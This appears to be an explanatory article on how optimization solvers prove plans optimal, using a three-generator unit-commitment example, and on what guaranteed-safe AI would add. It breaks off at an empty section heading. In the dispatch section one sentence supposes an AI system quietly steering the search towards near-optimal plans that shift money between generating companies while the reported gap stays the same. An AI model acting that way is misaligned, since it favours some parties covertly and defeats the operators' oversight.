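# What AI Adds to Certified Optimization in Operations Research

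## Background: mathematical programs and guaranteed-safe AI

Operations research applies mathematics to decisions about limited resources, such as which power stations to run, which lorry visits which customer or which nurse works which shift. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) traces the field from its origins in military planning during the Second World War to its later use in infrastructure, logistics and services. Its central tool is the mathematical program, which states a decision problem as variables, constraints and an objective to minimize or maximize. The word "program" is older than computer programming and means something closer to a plan. The variables are the planner's choices, the constraints are the conditions that any acceptable choice must meet, and the objective is the quantity, often cost, by which the planner ranks the choices.

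A group of AI researchers proposed guaranteed-safe AI in 2024 as a family of methods for building AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee about their effects on the world. Its proponents have named electricity grids and supply chains among the first places to try it. Planners in both fields already use mathematical programs whose answers come with proofs, which raises the question of what AI would add.

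### A scheduling problem with three generators

Grid operators face a version of the unit commitment problem every day. *A Polyhedral Study on Unit Commitment with a Single Type of Binary Variables* (2026) describes the problem as planning the output of a set of generators over several time periods at the lowest cost. Each start-up or shut-down has a fixed cost, and running a generator adds a cost that depends on its output. The three-generator example simplifies this to a single hour with a demand of 150 megawatts (MW). All three units start off, and each can run at any level from zero up to its capacity.

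| Unit | Capacity (MW) | Cost to switch on | Cost per megawatt-hour (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | £1,000 | £20 |
| B | 100 | £500 | £50 |
| C | 60 | £100 | £70 |

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the outputs of the three units in MW, and let *x*, *y* and *z* equal 1 if the corresponding unit is on and 0 if it is off. The mathematical program is then:

> minimize 1000*x* + 500*y* + 100*z* + 20*a* + 50*b* + 70*c*
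>
> subject to *a* + *b* + *c* = 150,
>
> 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 100*x*, 0 ≤ *b* ≤ 100*y*, 0 ≤ *c* ≤ 60*z*,
>
> and *x*, *y*, *z* each equal to 0 or 1.

The second line makes supply equal demand. The third ties each output to its switch. If *x* is 0, the upper limit on *a* is 0, and if *x* is 1, unit A can produce up to 100 MW.

This is a mixed-integer program, a mathematical program in which some variables must be whole numbers. It is also linear, since every expression is a sum of variables multiplied by constants. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)*, a primer from the maker of a commercial solver, explains that variables restricted to 0 or 1 represent decisions about whether to take an action, such as building a warehouse. Without that restriction, the cheapest answer to the example would switch unit B half on for half of its £500, which no operator can do.

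A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint in the model. Running A alone is infeasible because A cannot reach 150 MW. Running A at 100 and C at 50 is feasible and costs £6,600. The best plan runs A at 100 and B at 50, and costs £6,000, of which £1,500 is for switching and £4,500 for running. C is cheaper to switch on than B but more expensive to run, so the better partner for A depends on demand. It would be C if demand were just under 120 MW, and it is B above that. A planner must therefore decide the switches and the outputs together.

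### What a solver takes in and returns

A solver is a general-purpose program that takes a mathematical program and searches for the best feasible solution. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, give the standard input for a linear mixed-integer program: a list of objective coefficients, a table of constraint coefficients, the constants on the other side of the constraints, lower and upper limits for the variables, and a list of the variables that must be whole numbers. The input does not include the fact that the problem is about electricity, so the solver would treat the same numbers identically if they described three warehouses.

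A solver returns a plan along with information about how good it is. According to *Solutions*, a page in the manual of the open-source modelling package JuMP, a user can ask for the reason the solver stopped, the value of each variable, the objective value and the best known bound. A bound is a proved limit on how good any feasible solution can be, and the optimality gap is the difference between the bound and the objective value of the best solution found. The status "optimal" means that the solver has found a solution and proved that no other is better. For the three generators, the objective value and the bound would both be £6,000, so the gap would be zero.

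The gap is just as useful when the search stops early. If the solver ran out of time with the £6,600 plan and a bound of £5,900, the operator would not know the best plan, but would know that no plan could be more than £700 cheaper. In practice, "optimal" also means optimal within a small tolerance, which is one part in ten thousand in the sample report in Gurobi's *MIP Logging*.

A solver can also prove that no plan exists. If demand were 270 MW, no plan could meet it, because the three capacity limits add up to only 260 MW. This sum is a certificate, meaning data that a simple, separate program can use to check a claim without solving the problem again.

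Feasibility is easy to check in the same way, by putting the numbers into the constraints. JuMP has a function that does this and lists each violated constraint with the size of the violation. For a plan with A at 100 and B at 40, it would list the demand constraint, with a shortfall of 10. Optimality is harder to check because it is a claim about every other plan. Solvers establish it by ruling out whole groups of plans at once. Most solvers also use rounded arithmetic, and Hojny and colleagues point out that such solvers cannot produce independently checkable certificates of their results. Version 10 of SCIP, an open-source solver, added an exact mode that can produce them.

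### A correct solution and a faithful model

All of these proofs concern the model as written. If a clerk types 1,000 MW instead of 100 MW for the capacity of unit A, the solver will schedule A alone at 150 MW, at a cost of £4,000, and report the plan as optimal. The report is correct, since no cheaper plan satisfies the constraints in the file, but the plan will leave the grid 50 MW short because unit A can deliver only 100 MW.

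A solution is correct, relative to the model, if it has the properties the solver reports. A model is faithful if its variables, constraints and data match the real problem closely enough for the decision at hand. A solver can establish that a solution is correct but not that the model is faithful, because the real problem is not part of its input.

Models can be unfaithful by omission as well as by error. *Tight Formulations for Unit Commitment with Different Levels of Details* (2026) includes each unit's minimum output, how fast it can raise or lower its output, how long it must stay on or off, and how its output changes during start-up. The example has none of these. If unit B could not run below 60 MW, the £6,000 plan would be infeasible, and the best plan would run A at 90 MW and B at 60 MW for £6,300. Whether the omission matters depends on the decision. At a demand of 180 MW, B would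 run at 80 MW anyway, so the simpler model would give the right answer.

Modelers sometimes leave out details deliberately. Power flows on a real network follow the non-linear equations of alternating current (AC), but planners often replace them with a linear approximation called DC optimal power flow (DC OPF), which is much easier to solve. *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) compares the standard versions of the two problems and proves that no plan feasible in the approximation satisfies the AC equations. The discrepancy grows as the network becomes more heavily loaded. The same paper cites a report by the US energy regulator, according to which many grid operators solve the approximation first and then adjust the answer until it satisfies the AC equations. An inaccurate model can therefore provide a good starting point, provided that someone checks its answer against a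 more accurate one.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 illustrates how much a model of supply and demand leaves out. The expert panel's final report, published by the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2026), attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and generator disconnections. These findings do not fault any scheduling program, but the three-generator example has no variable for voltage, so no proof about it would be relevant to a failure of this kind.

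The distinction matters more now that AI systems write optimization models themselves. *ORPilot* (2026), which presents a tool for this purpose, lists a misidentified variable, an omitted constraint and a misread limit as errors that still leave the solver with an "optimal" solution. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) measured how often this happens by giving 11 general-purpose language models the same 561 modelling tasks, each with a verified reference answer. Claude Opus 4.6's optimization models produced an "optimal" status on 478 tasks, but the objective value matched the reference on only 442. GPT-5.5 had fewer "optimal" results, 470, but more correct ones, 447. Both systems now have stronger successors, so these error rates will become outdated. A more lasting problem is that the comparison required a reference answer, which a planner with a new problem does not have.

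### The three parts of guaranteed-safe AI

The proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) has three components. The world model is a formal description of the system and its surroundings, used to predict what would happen if the AI took a given action. The safety specification is a formal statement of what must or must not happen in that world model. The verifier is the procedure that provides the guarantee, which can be a proof that the specification is met, a proved bound on the probability that it is not, or an estimate of that probability that converges on the right value as computation increases.

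Formally, a policy is a rule that chooses the next action from past observations and actions. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may follow, because the probabilities themselves may be unknown. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that score. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

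In the three-generator example, the world model consists of the capacities, the demand figure and the assumption that the grid receives exactly what the generators produce. The safety specification is that supply equals demand. The verifier is the small program that substitutes the plan into the constraints and checks that they hold. The policy produces the same plan whatever it observes.

Mathematical programs differ from guaranteed-safe AI in two ways. First, a mathematical program keeps facts and requirements in one list of constraints, although "unit A cannot exceed 100 MW" describes the world and "supply must equal demand" expresses what people want from it. Guaranteed-safe AI separates them, which Dalrymple and colleagues see as an advantage because regulators and the public could openly dispute the assumptions and the requirements. Second, this safety specification does not include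 cost, so the £6,600 plan is as safe as the £6,000 one. The solver's proof about cost goes beyond what guaranteed-safe AI requires.

Both approaches give guarantees that hold only relative to a model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by noting that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also show how doubt about the model would weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over *n* steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With hourly steps and an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 97.6% over a day but under 0.02% over a year. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the real system, because a proof inside the model can't establish it.

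### What AI could contribute

Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that the three-part architecture is new. They trace it to a problem-solving program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961. If the architecture is old and optimizers already give proofs relative to a model, AI must contribute something else.

Operations research may instead contribute to AI. Dai and colleagues argue that generative AI lacks explicit constraints and verifiable feasibility, and that operations research can supply them, first as a solver, then as a guardrail and eventually as the architect of the system in which AI agents act. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour: the language model interprets the request and calls the tools, a trusted solver does the computation, and a separate check determines which numbers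 reach the operator. In a test on scheduling electric car charging, this arrangement reduced unmet energy demand by a factor of 7.5 to 9.5 compared with a language model alone. It did so by reproducing the solver's own optimum, so the AI made the solver easier to use but did not improve on its plan.

Still, a solver covers only part of the path from raw information to a decision, and AI could contribute at several points along it, starting with the data. The table of generators above was already complete, but a real operator has to assemble such figures from forecasts, outage notices and contracts. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British government research programme, lists extracting physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings among the tasks for AI. This task remains unsolved, and *NLData2Opt* (2026) found that leading methods performed worse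 when they had to derive a problem's parameters from text and data.

AI could also write the model. *TriVAL* (2026) calls modelling the main bottleneck that keeps non-specialists from using operations research on a large scale. A firm without a modeller would gain a great deal from a tool that removed this bottleneck, even if the solver and its proofs did not change. The gain depends on whether the firm can tell if a model represents its problem faithfully.

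Richer specifications are a third candidate. An operator may want a rule such as "once unit B starts, it stays on for four hours", or a limit of 1% on the probability of a shortfall. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that can express rules about time, probability and what would have happened otherwise. Operations research already has a standard constraint for the four-hour rule, so any claim of novelty has to be made separately for each rule.

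Speed and scale matter because the number of possible plans grows quickly. Three units have eight possible on/off patterns in one hour and about 4.7 × 10²¹ over 24 hours. AI might find good plans sooner or direct the solver's search. The operator could benefit without trusting the AI, because a feasibility check works the same way regardless of where the plan came from.

The last candidate, a learned controller, differs most from the example. It is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps the observed state to an action. For the three generators, it would take in any demand from 0 to 260 MW and return three outputs at once, without a solver. Checking one plan would not be enough, because the guarantee would have to cover every demand in that range. The goal in Dalrymple's programme thesis is a controller of this kind for a complex system, with proved limits on its probability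 of failure and better performance than controllers without a certificate.

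## How a solver proves that a plan is optimal

To prove that the £6,000 plan for the three generators is optimal, a solver must rule out every cheaper plan. Even this small problem has infinitely many plans, since each generator's output can take any value up to its capacity. Solvers therefore combine the constraints into a lower bound on the cost of all plans. If that bound is too weak, they split the problem into cases and derive a stronger bound for each.

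### A bound from the relaxed problem

The linear relaxation of a mixed-integer program is the same program without the requirement that some variables be whole numbers. In the three-generator example, *x*, *y* and *z* could then take any value from 0 to 1, so a planner could switch a unit half on for half the switching cost. The relaxation includes every real plan, along with many that no operator could carry out, so its lowest cost is never above that of the cheapest real plan. The relaxation is also much easier to solve.

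When switches can be fractional, a switching cost becomes a charge on each megawatt-hour. Unit A costs £1,000 to switch on and produces up to 100 MW, so switching adds £10 to its running cost of £20, for a total of £30 per megawatt-hour. The same calculation gives £55 for B and £71⅔ for C. The cheapest relaxed plan takes 100 MW from A and 50 MW from B, with B half on. It costs 100 × £30 + 50 × £55 = £5,750, which is a lower bound on the cost of any real plan.

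Someone who does not trust the solver can confirm this bound using a price of £55 per megawatt of demand and a rent of £25 per megawatt of A's capacity.

> cost ≥ 30*a* + 55*b* + 71⅔*c*, because *a* ≤ 100*x* makes the switching cost 1000*x* at least 10*a*, and likewise for B and C
>
> ≥ 55(*a* + *b* + *c*) − 25*a*, because 71⅔ is more than 55
>
> ≥ 55 × 150 − 25 × 100 = 5,750, because demand is 150 and A produces at most 100

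Multipliers of this kind are called dual prices. The £55 is what one more megawatt of demand would cost in the relaxed problem, where B would supply it, and the £25 is how far A's cost is below that price. Finding the prices that give the highest bound is itself a linear program, called the dual. In *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) rely on the central theorem about the dual, which states that if a linear program has an optimal solution, some set of prices proves that solution optimal.

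Slightly wrong prices still give a valid bound if the arithmetic that uses them is correct, and exact solvers depend heavily on this property. For example, a price of £54.90 and a rent of £24.90 would give a bound of 54.90 × 150 − 24.90 × 100 = £5,745, which is valid but £5 weaker.

### Proving that no plan exists

Multipliers can also prove infeasibility, as in the earlier case with a demand of 270 MW. Subtracting the sum of the three capacity limits, *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 260, from the demand constraint gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 10. The multipliers, here 1 for each limit, form a Farkas certificate, named after the mathematician Gyula Farkas, who published the underlying theorem in 1902. Every infeasible set of linear constraints has such a certificate.

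The theorem does not cover whole-number requirements. Suppose each generator could run only at full capacity or not at all. The possible totals would be 0, 60, 100, 160, 200 and 260 MW, so no plan could deliver 150 MW. The relaxation would still have a solution, with A fully on and B half on, so there would be no Farkas certificate. To prove infeasibility, a solver has to use the fact that each generator is either on or off.

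### Branch and bound

Solvers usually use that fact through branch and bound, which dates to a 1960 paper by Ailsa Land and Alison Doig. The solver finds a variable that should be whole but is fractional in the relaxed solution, and splits the problem on it. In the example, the only such variable is *y*, the switch for B, which equals one half.

If B is off, A and C must meet the demand. The best price is now £71⅔ and the rent on A is £41⅔, so the cost is at least 71⅔ × 150 − 41⅔ × 100 = £6,583.33. If B is on, the operator pays B's £500 in full, and each megawatt-hour from B then costs only £50. A price of £50 and a rent of £20 give a lower bound of 500 + 50 × 150 − 20 × 100 = £6,000. The relaxed solution in this case has A at 100 MW and B at 50 MW, with both fully on and C off. This is a real plan that costs exactly £6,000.

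Since B is either off or on, no plan costs less than £6,000. These two cases cover all eight on/off patterns, and a reader can check every step with a calculator.

*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) lists the three grounds on which a solver may close a case: the relaxation has no solution, the relaxed solution already has whole numbers where it needs them, or the bound is no better than the best plan found so far. The solver must split any other case again. The choice of variable and the order of the cases affect the speed of the search but not its correctness. Suppose the solver had processed "B off" first, when the best plan found was the £6,600 one that uses A and C. The bound of £6,583.33 would have left room for an improvement of up to £16.67, so the solver would have kept the case open. Once it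 found the £6,000 plan, it could have closed the case without further work.

The optimality gap is the difference between the cost of the best plan found so far and the overall bound, which is the lowest bound among the cases that could still contain a better plan. Before the split, the £6,600 plan and the bound of £5,750 would have left a gap of £850. A solver stops when the gap reaches zero or falls below a limit. According to Hoen and Gleixner, the default limit in commercial solvers is between 0.01% and 0.0001%, and users with a deadline, such as grid operators, can set a larger one.

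Solvers also tighten the relaxation with extra constraints called cutting planes, which exclude fractional solutions but no real plan. In the example, total capacity must cover demand, so 100*x* + 100*y* + 60*z* ≥ 150. Dividing by 100 gives *x* + *y* + 0.6*z* ≥ 1.5, so *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 1.5. The left side is a whole number in any real plan, so at least two units must be on, or *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2. Adding this constraint to the original relaxation raises the bound from £5,750 to £5,800.

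Larger problems can need millions of cases. One multiplier for each constraint is enough to prove a linear program's optimum, but Cheung and colleagues note that a mixed-integer program may have no short proof.

### The proof as a list of steps

Cheung and colleagues designed a file format, VIPR, that turns the tree of cases into a flat list. Each line contains a statement and a reason, and a checker reads the lines in order. To handle cases, the format allows a line to introduce an assumption, and the checker keeps track of which later lines depend on it. For the three generators, the list would look roughly like this:

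| Step | Statement | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B is off (*y* ≤ 0) | Assumption | Step 1 |
| 2 | Cost ≥ £6,583.33 | Price £71⅔, rent £41⅔ | Step 1 |
| 3 | B is on (*y* ≥ 1) | Assumption | Step 3 |
| 4 | Cost ≥ £6,000 | Price £50, rent £20 | Step 3 |
| 5 | Cost ≥ £6,000 | B is either off or on; steps 2 and 4 | Nothing |

The last line removes the assumptions, an operation that Cheung and colleagues call unsplitting. Besides unsplitting, the checker only has to add up multiples of earlier constraints and round, as in the step that produced *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2. It does not need information about how the solver chose its cases.

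*Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (Borst, Eifler and Gleixner, 2024) defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces, along with its solution, a certificate that others can verify independently. Because the proof can be checked, it doesn't matter where it came from. A language model could propose the prices in the table, and a bad proposal would give a weaker bound or fail the check, but a correct checker would not accept a false proof.

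### What most solvers return

Most industrial solvers return the plan, the bound and the gap without such a certificate, so the user has to trust the search that produced the bound. When Cheung and colleagues published their format, people usually checked a result by running several solvers and comparing their answers, or by confirming only that the plan was feasible and had the reported cost.

Part of the difficulty is that solvers round numbers. According to *Numerics in LP and MIP solvers* (Gleixner, 2024), virtually all solvers for mixed-integer programs use double-precision floating-point numbers, which hold about 15 digits. Because of the rounding errors, solvers accept small violations, typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a switch with the value 0.9999999 counts as 1. This is usually harmless for a grid operator, since a violation of 10⁻⁶ in a demand constraint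 written in megawatts is one watt.

A solver's tolerance becomes harmful when a model contains very large numbers. Suppose a modeller limits A's output to 100 MW in one constraint and, in another, ties the output to the switch with *a* ≤ 100,000,000*x*, choosing a huge constant to be safe. With *x* at 0.000001, A could run at full capacity, but a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would count the switch as off. The reported plan would include 100 MW from a unit listed as off, at a switching cost of a tenth of a penny. Gleixner gives a smaller example of the same effect and advises modellers to avoid such constants. He also shows that dividing a constraint by a million can change which solutions the solver accepts, even though the constraint means the same thing.

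### Exact solving and its certificates

The exact mode of SCIP 10, released in November 2025, works without tolerances. It reads the data of a linear mixed-integer program as fractions and requires a gap of exactly zero. Calculating entirely in fractions would be very slow, so the solver does most of the work in floating-point arithmetic and rounds every result in the safe direction. A lower bound on cost, for instance, may be slightly too low but never too high, as with the £5,745 above. If this method gives no usable bound, the solver solves the relaxation exactly.

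Exact arithmetic does not protect against programming errors. Modern solvers have several hundred thousand lines of code, and *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) calls it unrealistic to formally prove a whole solver correct. The practical alternative is for the solver to produce a certificate for each problem it solves. SCIP 10 can write one in the VIPR format, which contains the problem in exact numbers, the solution with its bounds, and the derivation steps.

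Users can check the certificate file with an ordinary C++ program or with one that its developers verified in HOL4. HOL4 is a proof assistant, which is software that checks mathematical proofs step by step, and the developers used it to prove that their program accepts only correct certificates. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) instead translates a certificate's steps into logical formulas for a general-purpose logic solver to check.

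The certificate doesn't cover presolve, in which the solver simplifies the problem before the search. At a demand of 170 MW, for example, presolve could fix A and B as "on", because no plan can reach 170 MW without both. Hojny and colleagues explain that the VIPR format cannot yet express that such steps are correct. SCIP therefore certifies the search on the simplified problem and separately records that the final plan is feasible in the original one. If a bug in presolve removed the best plan, the certificate could still be valid, but it would prove the final plan optimal only for the simplified problem.

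A separate method can certify presolve when every variable is 0 or 1 and all data are whole numbers. It does not apply to the three-generator example, because the generators' outputs are continuous. Certifying presolve is one case of proving that two models are equivalent. *RPX* (2026) concerns certificates of equivalence for models that AI agents have rewritten.

SCIP's user guide, *How to use the numerically exact solving mode*, states that certificates are incomplete if cutting planes are on, as they are by default. The user then has to run a script that fills in the missing steps before the checker can read the file.

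The exact mode was about ten times slower than the default mode when Hojny and colleagues compared them on a standard benchmark. With a limit of two hours per problem, the exact mode solved 161 instances and the default mode solved 342. Only part of the slowdown comes from exact arithmetic. When the team switched off every default-mode feature that the exact mode lacks, the exact mode was only three or four times slower. The gap should narrow as developers add exact versions of more features. Borst and colleagues, for example, made an earlier version of exact SCIP 23% faster by adding two techniques that derive information from the problem's constraints and from failed cases.

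### Certificates for a large computation

In the 2016 tests by Cheung and colleagues, solving a problem and writing its certificate took an average of 48 seconds on the 39 easier instances that their solver finished, while checking the certificate took 11.5 seconds. File size was a greater obstacle than checking time. Certificates for 17 of the 107 test problems reached the 10 GB limit, although many contained redundant steps. A clean-up program reduced one from 10 GB to 8 kilobytes, because the first bound already proved the result and the solver had spent the rest of the search looking for a plan to match it.

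In *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory*, Looney, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested the format on a much harder problem, using SCIP's exact mode to prove a case of Chvátal's conjecture, an open problem about collections of overlapping sets. Another researcher had earlier solved the same case in about five days without writing a certificate, which would have exceeded a terabyte and been too large for the checker to handle. Looney and colleagues split the problem into 38 smaller ones and obtained a certificate for each. The certificates totaled 14 GB, and the checker validated all of them in 1,970 seconds of processor time, taking at most 356 seconds per file.

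Solving the 38 problems with certificates took about 11.5 hours of total computing time, roughly twice as long as without them, and checking the certificates added only about 5%. The certificates do not cover the split into subproblems. Looney and colleagues justify the split with a mathematical proof and used a separate script to confirm that the pieces cover the whole problem, but they acknowledge that a certificate for this step would make the entire result verifiable. The result is encouraging for planners with large models, though someone may have to divide the problem cleverly before certification becomes practical.

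### Proof logging with VeriPB

Certificates are more common in the neighbouring field of pseudo-Boolean solving, where every variable is 0 or 1 and every constraint is a weighted sum with whole-number weights. Solvers in this field can write each deduction to a file as they run, which is called proof logging. The main format is VeriPB. *PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) describes its basic rules: add two constraints, multiply one by a whole number, divide one and round up, or reduce any weight that is larger than the constraint needs. Dividing by 100 and rounding up, for example, turns 100*x* + 100*y* + 60*z* ≥ 150 into *x* + *y* + *z* ≥ 2. Further rules cover arguments from symmetry, such as treating two identical generators as interchangeable.

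VeriPB also has a formally verified checker, CakePB. Szeider's tool imports the proofs into the proof assistant Lean, where mathematicians can use the results in larger proofs. His longest example has about 63,000 proof lines. The solver took 29 seconds to produce the result, and Lean took about 200 seconds to verify it.

Szeider also points out that a certificate cannot show whether the constraints describe the intended problem. For questions about graphs and numbers, he solves this by writing the problem in Lean and proving that the constraints match it. A grid planner can't do the same for a real power station, because the station has no formal definition to compare with the model. Neither an exact solver nor a verified checker would detect the clerk's typing error from the background section.

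### How often solvers are wrong

*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in both ordinary and exact solvers. Its method for pseudo-Boolean problems repeatedly solves a simplified problem with only some of the constraints, which gives a lower bound on the true minimum. In one variant, Gurobi solves the simplified problem quickly, and a slower solver that writes VeriPB proofs solves it again when Gurobi's answer would settle the whole problem. Proof logging showed that Gurobi had wrongly reported an optimum nine times, on four of the 1,786 test instances. The researchers also found four wrong results from the exact mode of SCIP, in a version that predates SCIP 10.

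Rounding could explain Gurobi's errors, but it should not affect a solver that uses exact arithmetic, so a programming error is the more likely cause in that solver. This is the best argument for using certificates rather than relying on exact arithmetic alone. Writing the proofs increased running time by a median of 10.7%, but the median check took almost six times as long as solving, and 29 of the 741 proofs could not be checked within ten hours.

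Hoen and Gleixner measured how often errors occur during the search. They ran SCIP with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, then used exact arithmetic to recheck every decision to close a case. Every decision was correct on 55 of 57 ordinary problems. On the remaining two, SCIP still reached the right answer for one and a very slightly suboptimal answer for the other. Of about 20 million closed cases, 0.0002% involved an error.

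The researchers also tested 50 problems chosen for their numerical difficulty. The error rate per case was still only 0.0054%, but half of the problems had at least one error, and one is enough to invalidate a result. SCIP reported one problem as infeasible although it has a solution with an objective value of 200, and gave an optimum of 0 for another whose true optimum is 10. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁹ removed many of the errors, but not all, and made the search longer.

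These figures come from a version of SCIP without cutting planes or most of presolve, so they do not give an error rate for commercial solvers. They suggest, however, that a planner with well-scaled data can usually rely on an uncertified "optimal" result. The risk lies mostly in models with extreme coefficients and in problems that are infeasible or nearly so. A false report of infeasibility could do more damage than a slightly suboptimal plan because it would leave the operator with no plan.

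The same experiment suggests a way to obtain certificates with less computation. Fast floating-point methods confirmed 94% of the decisions on the ordinary problems and more than 99% on the difficult ones. Hoen and Gleixner propose running the search with a fast solver, then certifying whatever can be confirmed and giving only the remaining cases to an exact solver. To compete with exact solvers, the method would still have to cover presolve and cutting planes.

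## What optimization guarantees in grid, transport and scheduling practice

Large grid operators solve the unit commitment problem every day with commercial solvers, which do not normally produce certificates. Within a few hours, operators get a plan that satisfies hundreds of thousands of constraints, with a proved limit on how far its cost can exceed the minimum. An AI system that took over the task would have to match this.

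### From bids to a commitment schedule

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) manages a grid across 15 US states with a peak demand of over 130,000 MW. Its day-ahead market begins with offers from generators, which state their costs and limits, and bids from buyers. Traders can add "virtual" bids, which are financial positions not tied to a power station. According to a 2007 MISO outline, staff then collect the expected network layout and exchanges with neighbouring grids, clear the offers against the bids, and publish schedules and prices.

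Clearing starts with unit commitment, the problem in the three-generator example. *On Improving Efficiency of Electricity Market Clearing Software* (Chen, Pan and Holzer, 2019) reports that MISO's version covers 36 time intervals. It includes operating limits that change during the day, caps on each unit's daily energy and number of starts, and reserves, which are capacity held back in case something fails. Streiffert, Philbrick and Ott describe a smaller problem, with 593 units over 48 hours, that has 637,943 variables and 615,792 constraints.

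Streiffert and his co-authors worked on the August 2004 switch to mixed-integer programming at PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. PJM's earlier software used a form of Lagrangian relaxation, which puts a price on each shared requirement, such as total demand, and schedules the generating units one at a time against those prices. The new method could compute an optimality gap, which the earlier version could not. It also made the software easier to extend, because developers could add a rule as a constraint without redesigning the algorithm.

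Solvers had only just become fast enough to reach a 0.1% gap within the time limit. On the 593-unit problem, one version of the solver CPLEX hit its 1,800-second limit before reaching that gap. A later version reached it in 386 seconds and found a schedule worth $99,685 more. The objective was about $260 million, so a 0.1% gap still leaves room for an improvement of up to about $260,000.

Operators accept a small optimality gap. Streiffert and colleagues considered 0.1% acceptable for the day-ahead market and 0.5% for the later check that enough units are running. They thought a schedule 1% from the optimum would be too hard to justify to the companies whose plants it left out. MISO also stops optimizing at a gap of 0.1%.

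The savings from the switch are harder to establish than the gap. SEMO's *Solver Choice in the SEM* compared the two methods for the Irish market and found lower production costs with mixed-integer programming in over 83% of cases, but both methods stopped early, so both sets of schedules were suboptimal. MISO estimated the benefit of its new markets at $2.1 billion to $3.0 billion for 2007 to 2010, but that figure covers the whole market reform, and the solver's share is unknown.

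Time also constrains the process. MISO had six hours to clear its market in 2005 and has had three since November 2016, although the model has grown. Gisin, Gu and David (2017) reported in *Factors Impacting Large-scale Security Constrained Unit Commitment Performance and Day-Ahead Market Software* that operators took two to three hours to post results and often needed several reruns. They also reported that software speed sometimes determined the market's design. A faster method could therefore be valuable even if it found the same schedules, because operators could use a more detailed model.

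### Surviving the loss of any one element

A grid should keep working if any single line, transformer or generator fails, a rule known as N-1. Suppose unit A in the three-generator example lies outside the town and supplies it over two identical lines, each rated at 70 MW. With A at 100 MW, each line carries 50 MW. If one line failed, the other would carry all 100 MW and overload. The operator must therefore limit A to 70 MW in advance. The cheapest plan is then A at 70 MW and B at 80 MW, for £6,900, so protection against this failure costs £900.

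MISO tests about 1,000 pre-selected failures against about 10,000 monitored network branches in each of 36 intervals. That makes 360 million possible constraints, far too many for one model. Chen and colleagues describe how MISO avoids writing them all down. The solver starts with a watchlist of about 200 network constraints per interval, which staff choose from experience. A separate program, the simultaneous feasibility test, then calculates the flows after each failure and returns any violated limits, and the solver runs again with those limits added. One production case went as follows:

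| Round | Commitment run (seconds) | Network test (seconds) | Constraints added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | 1,212 | 211 |
| 2 | 623 | 764 | 10 |
| 3 | 731 | 768 | 5 |
| 4 | 689 | – | – |

The whole sequence took 5,185 seconds, over half of it in the network test. The HIPPO prototype, which MISO developed with a US national laboratory and other partners, runs a much faster test inside the solver whenever the solver finds a better plan. It finished the same case in 798 seconds on parallel hardware, and the median speed-up across MISO's test cases was ninefold. These gains came mainly from better linear algebra and parallel computing, and machine learning played a minor role, so the baseline for judging an AI method's speed includes conventional engineering.

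The order of these steps affects the guarantee. Pan (2020) shows that operators in practice run the commitment problem only a few times, then fix the on/off decisions and adjust only the outputs when further network violations appear. This is faster but suboptimal.

This can raise costs, as in the example with three generators. At a demand of 115 MW, and without the line limit, the cheapest plan is A at 100 MW and C at 15 MW, for £4,150. If the network test then limits A to 70 MW and the on/off decisions stay fixed, C has to supply 45 MW and the plan costs £5,650. Switching on B instead of C would have cost £5,150. The original bound of £4,150 is still valid, because an extra constraint cannot make the cheapest plan cheaper, but the gap from the commitment run no longer applies to the published schedule. HIPPO avoids the problem by accepting a plan only after it passes the network test.

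### Dispatch, prices and side payments

Once the on/off decisions are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program called security-constrained economic dispatch. It sets each unit's output, and its dual prices become the market prices. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), which presents a set of simulated electricity markets, describes separating commitment from dispatch and pricing as common practice.

The prices may not cover a generator's start-up cost. When demand is 150 MW, again without the line limit, the best plan runs A at 100 MW and B at 50 MW. One more megawatt would come from B, so the price is £50 per megawatt-hour. B earns £2,500 but costs £3,000 to start and run, so it would lose £500 by following the optimal plan. Operators compensate generators for such losses with side payments called uplift.

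Generators can also earn very different profits under plans with the same total cost, a problem that Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren discuss for electricity markets. At a demand of 120 MW, A can supply 100 MW and either B or C the other 20 MW, and both plans cost £4,500. A makes a profit of £2,000 with B, at a price of £50, and £4,000 with C, at a price of £70. A proof of optimality gives the operator no reason to prefer either plan. An AI system that steered the search towards certain near-optimal plans could therefore shift money between companies without changing the reported gap.

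### What the linear network model leaves out

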